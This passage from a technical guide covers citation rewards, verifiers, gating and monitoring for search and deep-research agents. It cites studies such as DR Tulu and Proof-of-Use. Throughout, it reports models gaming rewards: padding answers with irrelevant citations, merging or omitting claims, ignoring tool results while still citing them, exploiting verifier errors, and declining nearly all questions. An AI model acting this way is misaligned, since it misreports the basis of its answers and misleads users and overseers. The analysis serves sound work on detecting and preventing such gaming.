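| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

Each row is a single run. By the end of training, the explanations scored 0.940 on the sufficiency verifier and 0.974 on the recall verifier, although both models were worse than when they started. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision.

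The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In ten further runs with different software and settings, training on sufficiency always gave a lower true score than training on the exact measure, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller, but none accounted for it.

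The padded model also cited nearly every feature when tested on real security policies it had not seen in training, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It had the highest F1 of all the models tested, so F1 did not show that the padding had carried over to new material, much as in the example where four of five passages were relevant.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training with it. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier ranked the worse explanation in a pair above the better one. The sufficiency verifier did so in 20.8% of pairs and the recall verifier in 13.2%. A developer could test a citation reward similarly by adding irrelevant passages to a well-cited answer and checking whether the score falls.

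### DR Tulu's reward for format, recall and precision

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open deep research agent with 8 billion parameters to write long cited reports. The main reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question. A separate citation reward uses a judge to score each claim:

- recall *r* = 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't
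- precision *p* = 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim, and 0 if they aren't
- claim score = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0
- citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

An uncited claim scores 0 if the judge labels it as needing a citation and 1 otherwise. The reward therefore discourages both invented identifiers and missing citations.

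It does much less to discourage padding. The judge gives one precision verdict on the combined text of all the passages cited for a claim. In the example with five passages per claim, that text includes the supporting passage, so the judge may rate it both supportive and relevant. The answer would then get the full reward of 1, even though four out of five citations are useless.

Trivial claims can also raise the reward. Suppose a report makes eight claims that need citations, the cited passages fully support four of them, and the other four score 0. If all the identifiers exist, the reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70. Adding eight remarks that need no citation raises the average claim score to 0.75 and the reward to 0.85. Leaving out the four unsupported claims instead would raise the reward to 1, although the report may lose points on the rubrics for missing content.

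Merging claims also raises the score, if the program that extracts claims doesn't split the merged sentence. A supported claim and an unsupported one average 0.5 when scored separately, but get 0.67 when scored as a single claim with partial support.

These weaknesses follow from the formula, but the measured results were good. On SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers during training and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the test answers, so the improvement did not depend on using the same judge.

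The citation reward's contribution is less clear. The researchers switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving and slowed training considerably. They switched it back on for the last 650 steps because citation performance was dropping. In a separate comparison, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward, and the SQAv2 scores were 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. That score averages four measures, two of them about citations, so the reward probably made little difference over that period. The later drop suggests that citation quality may decline during longer training without the reward, but there was no comparison run to confirm this.

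The rubrics can also change during training. A language model compares the agent's latest answers and adds criteria that penalize bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, but they don't report how often this happened.

One of the finished agent's published answers has a related weakness. Its conclusion, that a gene variant most likely causes disease through a harmful gain of function, is outside the citation tags. The cited phrase that follows says only that ClinVar, a public database, classifies the variant as pathogenic. A source can support that phrase without supporting the conclusion. A single answer can't show how common this is or whether the citation reward caused it.

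### A penalty for citing everything

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that searches Wikipedia and can decline to answer. They use the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved document to maximize coverage, and added a penalty to prevent it. Coverage here means the share of the facts needed for the answer that appear in the cited documents. The training signal is:

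- 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

The outcome score depends on whether the agent answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines. The redundancy score is 0 if every citation is useful, 0.25 if fewer than a quarter are irrelevant or repetitive, 0.5 if a quarter to a half are, and 1 if more than half are.

The list of needed facts is fixed in advance, so the agent cannot raise coverage by adding trivial claims, merging claims or leaving out hard ones. However, the method needs questions with known evidence, so a developer can use it in training but an operator can't use it to score answers to new questions.

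The penalty reduces the incentive to pad answers with citations but doesn't remove it. Once more than half of an answer's citations are useless, the agent can add more without increasing the penalty. For example, answers with one useful citation out of five and one out of fifty both get the maximum penalty.

Before adding the three scores, the program standardizes each one within a group of 16 answers to the same question, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This can make a tiny gain in coverage count as much as a large one. Suppose eight answers are padded and eight are careful, their outcomes are the same, and padding raises coverage from 0.95 to 1. After standardizing, the padded answers get +1 for both coverage and redundancy, and the careful ones get −1 for both. Because coverage has a weight of 3 and redundancy a weight of −1, the padded answers score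 3 − 1 = 2 and the careful ones score −2. If padding adds nothing to coverage, only the redundancy penalty remains and the careful answers score higher. In real groups, coverage also varies for other reasons, which weakens the effect.

The paper's main results cover accuracy and how often the agent declined to answer, so they don't show whether the penalty prevented padding. With the researchers' preferred setting, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

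One experiment shows how strongly a model can learn to avoid difficult claims. The researchers gave an agent a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining to answer and 1 for a correct answer. When they trained it without first showing it example searches, it declined 99.9% of questions. The experiment rewarded declining rather than citations, but a citation reward that ignores missing claims could create a similar incentive.

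### Proof-of-Use and tool-call hacking

A model may also learn to search and cite without using what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. By its definition, an agent earns high rewards for correct format and answers, but its reasoning and actions don't depend on what its tools return. This can happen because the usual rewards don't measure whether the tool's results led to the answer.

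Their method requires the agent to state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite the passages that helped. The reward averages three parts:

- **Citation validity:** A step earns +1 if its format is correct, its citations are consistent with its verdict and the cited identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sensitivity to evidence:** If the agent called the results helpful, a program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. The reward is the resulting drop in the probability of the verdict "helpful". If the agent called them unhelpful, the program replaces one passage with invented text that seems relevant, and the reward is the rise in that probability.
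- **The answer:** This part combines a check that the cited passages support the answer with a check that the answer is correct. The weight shifts toward correctness as the agent becomes more accurate.

In the museum example, the agent might give the verdict "helpful" with a probability of 0.9 after reading the ticket page. If the probability falls to 0.2 when the program replaces the page with text about gardening, the agent earns 0.7 for sensitivity.

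This penalizes invented identifiers and makes it harder to ignore the search results completely. But the sensitivity test checks only the verdict, not the final answer. An agent could learn to recognize whether a passage is about museum tickets, give the right verdict, and still answer "18" from memory. Changing the age limit on the page and checking whether the answer changes, as in Abbas and colleagues' test, would detect that.

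The formula may also encourage the agent to cite unnecessary passages. Suppose two of five passages give the age limit and the agent cites only one. When the program replaces that passage, the other stays in the input, so the agent may still find the results helpful. If the agent cites all five, the program replaces both and the reward is likely to be larger. The support check also uses all the cited passages together, and no part of the reward penalizes irrelevant ones. A separate weakness of the test with invented text is that it rewards the agent for relying on a plausible passage that may be false.

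When a language model judged whether answers were correct, the agent scored higher than every rival on all seven question sets, by 1.8 to 10.6 percentage points. When answers were scored by word overlap with the reference answers, it led on only four. GPT-4o-mini was apparently the judge in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned to write answers that this judge marks correct. It may also have worded correct answers differently from the references. Neither measure tests the quality of its citations.

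The evidence for tool-call hacking is mixed. Ma and colleagues trained a comparison agent with the same tools but rewarded it only for format and correct answers. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. The agent relied heavily on web search, but it may still have used the search results.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent called the result unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this difference was consistent but show only one case and don't report how often it occurred. The test also resembles the Proof-of-Use agent's training, which rewarded it for noticing replaced evidence.

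### Learning the verifier's mistakes

Even a reward with well-chosen ratios depends on a verifier, and a model can learn to exploit the verifier's errors. If the verifier often mistakes a passage on the right topic for support, training may teach the model to cite more such passages. None of the experiments with citation rewards measured this directly, but there is evidence from other tasks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with two different verifiers to answer medical and science questions. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. Performance peaked at 0.293 at step 200 with the weaker verifier, but kept improving until the end of training with the stronger one, reaching 0.316. Even the stronger verifier still gave credit for improvements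 that the panel rejected.

A weaker judge does not always cause visible harm. Shao and colleagues repeated part of their training with Qwen3-8B, the small model DR Tulu started from, as both judge and rubric writer. After 1,000 steps, the SQAv2 score was 85.3, compared with 85.8 with GPT models in both roles. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the language model judge did no measurable harm either. It preferred the worse explanation in only 9% of test pairs and, unlike the sufficiency verifier, did not favor padding. These results suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the error rate, and that mistakes do the most harm when the model can easily learn to trigger them.

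Developers can look for this problem by scoring the same answers with other verifiers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends a panel of verifiers that were not used in training. A model that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier will score well with that verifier and poorly with the panel. The survey also warns that a verifier's accuracy before training may not hold afterward, because training shifts the model's output toward cases that the verifier gets wrong. An operator who monitors citations with the training verifier could therefore miss the errors that the model has learned to get past it.

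Another precaution is to give secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained a medical search agent, a separate reward for format kept rising while correctness showed no clear improvement. When the agent received the format reward only for correct answers, both improved. *OpenReward* (2025) applied the same condition to a reward for calling tools and found that removing it led to excessive searching. Applied to citations, this condition would stop a model from earning credit for a well-cited wrong answer, but the model could still answer correctly from memory and pad the answer with citations.

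*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a support judge. The model reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed, searches for the missing source and selects one paper. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. The model cannot increase its reward by adding extra citations because it can select only one paper, and it cannot invent a source because it must choose from its search results. Training raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from papers published after those used in training.

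The reward depends on matching the author's citation, so a model gets no credit for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and full credit for matching a poor choice. It also works only for text that already has a citation, so it can train a model to find sources but can't check the claims in a new answer.

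## When to block an answer and when only to monitor

The operator must decide what the system does when a citation check fails. A gate changes what the user sees, while a monitor only records the result. The choice depends on the signal and on what the gate would do, because a false alarm does more harm when it withholds a whole answer than when it adds a warning.

### Six possible actions

Suppose a check flags the museum assistant's claim that visitors under 18 enter free.

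| Action | What the visitor sees | Cost if the claim was fine |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | An apology or a link to the museum | The whole answer |
| Retry | A later answer, perhaps a different one | Delay and computing time |
| Remove the claim | The answer without the price | One useful claim |
| Mark the claim | The claim with a warning | Some trust in a correct claim |
| Send to review | The answer, once a person has checked it | Staff time and a long wait |
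| Log | The original answer | Almost nothing |

Logging is the only action that counts as monitoring. The others, including removing a claim, are gates. Removing even one claim can change the meaning of what remains. If the assistant writes that under-18s enter free but everyone pays for special exhibitions, removing the second claim leaves a family expecting a free exhibition.

Four tests help decide whether a signal should trigger an action: how often it is wrong, what each kind of error costs, how much delay it adds, and how easily a model can satisfy it without better evidence. The first two combine into a rule. Acting on flags is worthwhile only when:

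- cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm > false flags / correct flags

If a check raises four false flags for every correct one, acting on its flags is worthwhile only if a missed case does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. The same check may therefore justify showing a warning but not blocking the answer.

### Five signals as gates

| Signal | Typical false alarm | Delay | Easy way to pass |
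|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model honestly reports finding nothing | Almost none | Attach any citation |
| Coverage | One marker covers a whole paragraph | Little, unless a model splits the claims | Cite every retrieved passage |
| Existence | A real page blocks the program | Almost none in a closed collection, seconds on the web | Cite a real but irrelevant page |
| Support score | The verifier misjudges a good citation | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | Word the claim like the passage |
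| Causal probe | The model knew the fact but also read it | At least one extra run | React to altered text but answer from memory |

**Presence.** A missing citation can reveal that the system never searched, but the operator can usually check that in the search log. Blocking every answer without a citation also blocks honest refusals. It would have rejected many of the better answers in Naboulsi's experiment, where letting the model express uncertainty reduced both citations and fabrication. Demanding a citation on a retry may lead the model to invent one. A missing citation justifies at most one retry, and none if the model declined to answer.

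The argument for a coverage gate is that low coverage guarantees low citation recall. But a fixed threshold treats short and long answers differently. At 80%, an answer with three claims needs a citation for all of them, while a report with 20 claims can leave four uncited, including the one the user asked about. It is more useful to retry or mark an answer only when its main claim, or any medical claim or figure, has no citation.

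The **existence** of the cited source is the best signal to block on. In a closed collection, the check is fast and definite, and no reader benefits from a citation to a document that doesn't exist. After removing the citation, the program should treat the claim as uncited. Otherwise the user gets the same unsupported sentence without the link that might have exposed it. On the web, a program can't determine whether many addresses exist, so "could not check" shouldn't trigger the same action as "does not exist". Allowing only addresses that the system's own search returned avoids most of this problem.

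**Causal probes** are too slow and, judging by Abbas and colleagues' tests, too inaccurate for blocking individual answers. They are better suited to deciding whether to release a new model, which requires only a reliable overall rate.

A support score measures what the operator wants to know more directly than a citation count does, but whether it can justify blocking an answer depends on how common unsupported citations are.

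### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 50 are unsupported. The table applies the error rates that Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact.

| | AttrScore-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations flagged | 27 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Supported citations flagged | 95 of 950 | 513 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 22% | 8% |
| False flags per correct flag | 3.5 | 11.2 |

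GPT-4o catches nearly all the unsupported citations, but 92% of its flags are wrong because supported citations outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1. Acting on its flags is therefore worthwhile only if missing an unsupported citation does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true when the action is showing a small warning beside a drug dose, but it is unlikely when the action is withholding an answer about museum tickets.

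The result changes with the base rate, the share of citations that are unsupported. If half of the 1,000 citations were unsupported, AttrScore would flag 270 of those 500 and 50 of the 500 supported ones, so 84% of its flags would be correct. An operator can therefore make a support gate's flags more reliable by applying it only to question types where citations are often unsupported.

False alarms are probably less common in ordinary use than the SciFact rates suggest, because GPT-4o flags 56% of citations in this example but flagged only about 7% of citations in models' answers. The operator therefore has to measure the rates on the system's own answers.

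Blocking a whole answer whenever one of its citations is flagged increases the rate of false alarms. If a verifier wrongly flags 3% of good citations and its errors are independent, this rule will block 26% of answers with ten good citations. At AttrScore's false-flag rate of 10% on SciFact, it will block 65%. Acting only on the flagged claim avoids this.

Withholding can still be worthwhile when wrong answers are common. Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent to decline questions and varied the reward for declining. Without a reward, the agent answered 55.2% of questions correctly and 43.6% wrongly. With a fixed reward of 0.8, it declined 44.1%, answered 42.6% correctly and answered 13.3% wrongly. Per 100 questions, it avoided about 30 wrong answers and lost about 13 correct ones.

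Adjusting the reward to each question's difficulty lost fewer correct answers than using a fixed reward of 0.2. The agent got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong with the adjusted reward, compared with 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong with the fixed one. A gate might also benefit from different thresholds for different kinds of question, but this agent learned during training when to decline, and a check added afterward may not work as well.

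### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

An operator can choose the share of unsupported citations to catch and calculate the threshold from labeled examples, rather than set it by trial and error. Goo and colleagues do this with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any verifier that produces a score.

The operator first collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, runs the verifier on them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the operator will tolerate missing a share α of unsupported citations, then:

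- *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
- threshold = the *k*th lowest score

The program flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 199 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th score.

This works because a new unsupported citation from the same source as the 199 is equally likely, before the verifier scores it, to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. In 180 of those places its score is no higher than the threshold, so the program catches it with a probability of at least 180/200, or 90%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is.

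The "+ 1" matters when examples are scarce. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, the corrected rule caught 92% of unsupported citations on average, while using the 90% point of the scores without the correction caught 85%. With about 200 examples, the difference almost disappeared.

The guarantee holds on average across possible sets of examples, so a particular set can give a lower catch rate. With 199 examples, the true catch rate will usually be between 86% and 94%.

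The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so with a poor verifier the method creates a heavy review load and is not a good way to decide which answers to block. For example, a verifier that assigned scores at random would still catch 90% of unsupported citations, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations.

### When the guarantee fails

The argument holds only if new unsupported citations resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues tested a case where they differed. They set a threshold using QASA passages that did not answer the question and were easy for the verifier to reject. They then applied it to unsupported SciFact claims, whose passages were on the right topic and scored much higher.

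| Target catch rate | Threshold | Easy examples caught | Hard examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

An operator who trusted the 90% guarantee would have missed nearly two thirds of the 71 hard cases. That is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is 48%.

Raising the threshold to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on the hard examples, but it would flag about 46% of the citations in the models' answers. At the original threshold, the program flagged 3.3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6.1% from PaperQA2. For a report with 200 citations, the reviewer would have to check about 92 citations instead of about 7 to 12. Citations in ordinary use are probably harder to judge than the QASA examples and easier than the SciFact ones, so the true catch rate at the original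 threshold probably lies between 37% and 90%.

Goo and colleagues recommend labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the operator's own system and recalculating the threshold. Using only flagged citations leaves out the unsupported ones that scored too well to be flagged, so the new threshold would be too low. A random sample of all citations avoids this bias but takes more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 199 of them means checking about 4,000.

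A smaller sample can still give a valid threshold. With 19 unsupported examples, which would take about 380 checks, *k* is 18 and the average catch rate is 90%. But the rate for any one threshold could easily be as low as 74%, so an operator with a strict safety requirement needs more examples.

### Retrying until an answer passes

A retry seems safer than showing a flagged answer, but repeated retries weaken the gate. Suppose the documents don't contain the answer to a question, and the model writes an unsupported answer each time. If the gate misses 10% of these answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is:

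- 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The system stops at the first answer that passes, so it selects an answer on which the verifier made a mistake.

Retries also recover good answers that the gate wrongly blocked, which is why operators use them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions have an answer in the documents, and the model always answers those correctly. The gate blocks 30% of these correct answers and lets through 10% of the unsupported answers to the other 100 questions.

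| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 630 | 898 |
| Unsupported answers shown | 10 | 41 |
| Share of shown answers that are unsupported | 1.6% | 4.4% |

With five attempts, users see many more correct answers, but the share of unsupported answers nearly triples. To keep the total miss rate at 10% over five independent attempts, the gate could miss at most 2.1% on each attempt.

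In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If the model repeats the same claim and the verifier gives it the same score, retrying changes little. If the system includes the verifier's feedback in the next prompt, the model may correct the claim or just find wording that passes. The operator should limit the number of attempts and log the first result as well as the last, because the final answers have all passed the gate and their pass rate doesn't measure quality.

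### Thresholds and actions in commercial checks

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell checks that compare an answer with source texts, but their scores and default actions differ.

| Provider | Result | Documented threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Scores for grounding and relevance | 0.7 suggested for some uses | Block or only report |
| Google | Support score and citations | 0.6 by default for citations | Left to the developer's application |
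| Microsoft | Grounded or ungrounded | None in the overview | Report, or correct the text |

Amazon's check is part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, developers can set thresholds from 0 to 0.99, and Bedrock blocks responses that score below them. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig* lists a second option, which leaves the response unchanged and returns the check's result in a technical record. Developers can use it to learn how many answers a threshold would block before enforcing it.

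The check has two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational wording. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for those uses on the Standard tier and advises testing thresholds again after changing tiers. Updating the configuration without naming a tier resets it to Classic, so a developer can accidentally apply the old threshold to a different scale.

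AWS evaluates all the source texts together, so its score doesn't measure whether each citation points to the right source. Streaming displays an answer as the model writes it, so users may see an irrelevant response before the check marks it. A gate that must keep users from seeing such responses has to hold the answer back until the check finishes.

Google Cloud's support score is roughly the share of claims that the sources support. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim would score about 0.9 and pass a threshold of 0.7, even if the unsupported claim were the one the user asked about. The service can also score each claim, which is safer for deciding whether to block an answer. It uses a separate threshold of 0.6 to select which passages to cite.

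An answer can get a high support score even when its citation is bad. In one of Google Cloud's documentation examples, the answer says that the film *Titanic* "was released in 1997" and gets a support score of 0.99. The passage cited for that sentence is about the ship and its sinking in 1912, and doesn't mention the film's release date. Another source text contains the date, so the claim is supported, but a reader who follows the citation won't find it.

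Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live use and a slower mode that returns explanations with its results. Microsoft recommends the slower mode for development. Microsoft's annotations can also include the position of the flagged text, so an application could mark a sentence instead of blocking the answer.

An optional preview feature rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024. The feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This drops the date, so it presents an old figure as current and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Automatic correction is therefore risky when the sources may be out of date.

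### Removing claims or asking the model to repair them

Gupta's VerityGate experiments on credit card recommendations also compare filtering with repair. In the filter condition, the program removed claims that failed its fixed rules. In the repair condition, it first sent the errors back to the model for one more attempt. The table shows averages over 150 answers per model, all generated with the full evidence in the prompt.

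| Model | Claims passing, filter only | Claims passing, with repair | Passing claims per answer, filter only | Passing claims per answer, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair raised the pass rate for every model, though Llama's increase could be chance. But users of Llama and Sonnet would have received fewer passing claims, and GPT-4o-mini's small gain in passing claims was not statistically significant. Dividing the passing claims by the pass rate shows that GPT-4o-mini's answers shrank from about 8.1 claims to 6.2, so its pass rate rose mainly because it made fewer failing claims.

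The selection rule may have contributed. After a repair, the program kept whichever version had fewer failing claims, which favors a short answer over a long one with more passing claims. An operator who uses repair should therefore track both the number and the rate of passing claims. A second repair by Sonnet brought no clear improvement.

Filtering can also leave nothing to show. Even after repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers had no passing claims, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. Gupta suggests falling back on a fixed template. The check adds almost no delay, typically about nine microseconds for an answer with 14 claims.

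Many rejected claims may have been accurate. All 841 of Sonnet's failures after repair came from breaking a rule about which type of evidence a claim must cite, such as by citing a card comparison for a claim about a fee. The original prompt did not explain which type each claim needed. Human raters agreed with 22 of 25 rejections under this rule, but on a separate sample that tested the other rules, their majority verdict matched the program's only half the time. An operator should read a sample of rejected claims before using such a filter to block answers, because the rule or the prompt may be at fault.

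### Monitoring support beside coverage

A monitor should measure coverage and citation recall on the same random sample of claims, with people judging whether the cited passages support each claim. Coverage minus recall is the share of claims that have a citation but lack full support.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Cited but not fully supported | 8% | 15% | 27% |

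The additional citations rarely support their claims, so coverage alone gives a false impression of steady improvement. The widening gap between coverage and recall should trigger an investigation. If both fall together, the operator might first check for a failed search or missing markers. If only recall falls, the documents or the retriever may have changed.

Rasheed and colleagues propose a similar pair of measures for research agents. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace back to sources, and provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. They call coverage "necessary but insufficient" and also propose measuring the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses and the average time an expert needs to check a claim. Teams can use the average time to estimate review time. For example, at three minutes per claim,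 checking 400 claims takes 20 hours.

The sample size determines which changes the operator can detect. If 10% of 400 randomly chosen claims are unsupported, the margin of error is:

- 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points

Comparing two samples is harder. If the true rate rose from 10% to 15%, two samples of 400 claims would show a statistically significant difference only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 680 claims per sample. These figures assume that the claims are independent, so it is better to take one claim from each of many answers than all the claims from a few.

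The operator should also split the results by question type. Suppose 20% of claims in medical answers are unsupported, compared with 8% elsewhere. If medical questions grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises from 9.2% to 11.6%, even though the system performs no worse on either type. But dividing 400 claims among eight types leaves only 50 for each, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It makes more sense to choose a few types where errors would do the most harm and sample those more heavily.

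Between human checks, a verifier can score every answer, and the operator can correct its flag rate for known errors:

- estimated unsupported share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example with 1,000 citations, AttrScore flagged 12.2%. With a catch rate of 54% and a false-flag rate of 10%, the formula gives the true rate of 5%. But if the operator estimated the false-flag rate at 8%, the formula would give 9.1%. Because a small error in the false-flag rate can nearly double the result, the verifier is better for spotting sudden changes than for measuring the true rate.

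This verifier should differ from the one used in training and from the gate's verifier, which has already accepted every answer users see. The human sample should also include blocked answers, since the answers users saw can't show how many good ones the gate withheld.

### Tracing a fault to one stage of an agent

A monitor can show that a deep research agent's citations are getting worse without showing which part of the system to fix. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace each unsupported sentence back through the agents that handled it. In the systems they tested, a searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

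The method compares each agent's output with the input that agent received. GPT-5 mini acts as the judge:

1. It looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent hallucinated.
2. It sets aside input passages without citations. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output. If they leave out a source the sentence needs, the error is insufficient citations.

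If the sentence passes, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches a source document. It therefore doesn't attribute the error to an orchestrator that accurately repeats a claim that a researcher agent made up.

The researchers tested three open systems on 20 research tasks.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
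|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit need different repairs. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of the source documents, which a simple check against the list of sources would catch. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Those citations would pass the same check, so catching the error would require checking whether the source supports the statistic.

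The 84.7% share for AI-Q's orchestrator is surprising, because it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, while the researcher did so in 70.8%. One reason is that much of the researcher's output never reaches the report. The tracing method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it starts with the final report and stops at the first error. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. The earlier stages may therefore also have made errors in the cases attributed to the orchestrator.

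Human annotators chose the same label as the program for 38 of 50 sentences (76%). The labels are accurate enough to show where errors concentrate, but not to determine the cause of any single error. The method also depends on detailed logs of what each agent received and wrote. Saving the text of each source in those logs lets reviewers check the version the agent read, even if the page has since changed.

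Rasheed and colleagues argue for blocking unverified claims while the agent is still working, before later steps build on them. This could stop errors early, but false alarms would accumulate across stages. If each of three checks wrongly removes 10% of the good claims that reach it, the report will be missing about 27% of the good claims. Fixing the stage that causes the errors avoids that loss.

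Hirsch and colleagues tried two such fixes with AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The second replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, and precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and 94.1% with the extracts. The reports' quality scores hardly changed. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the improvement of about five points needs confirmation on more tasks.
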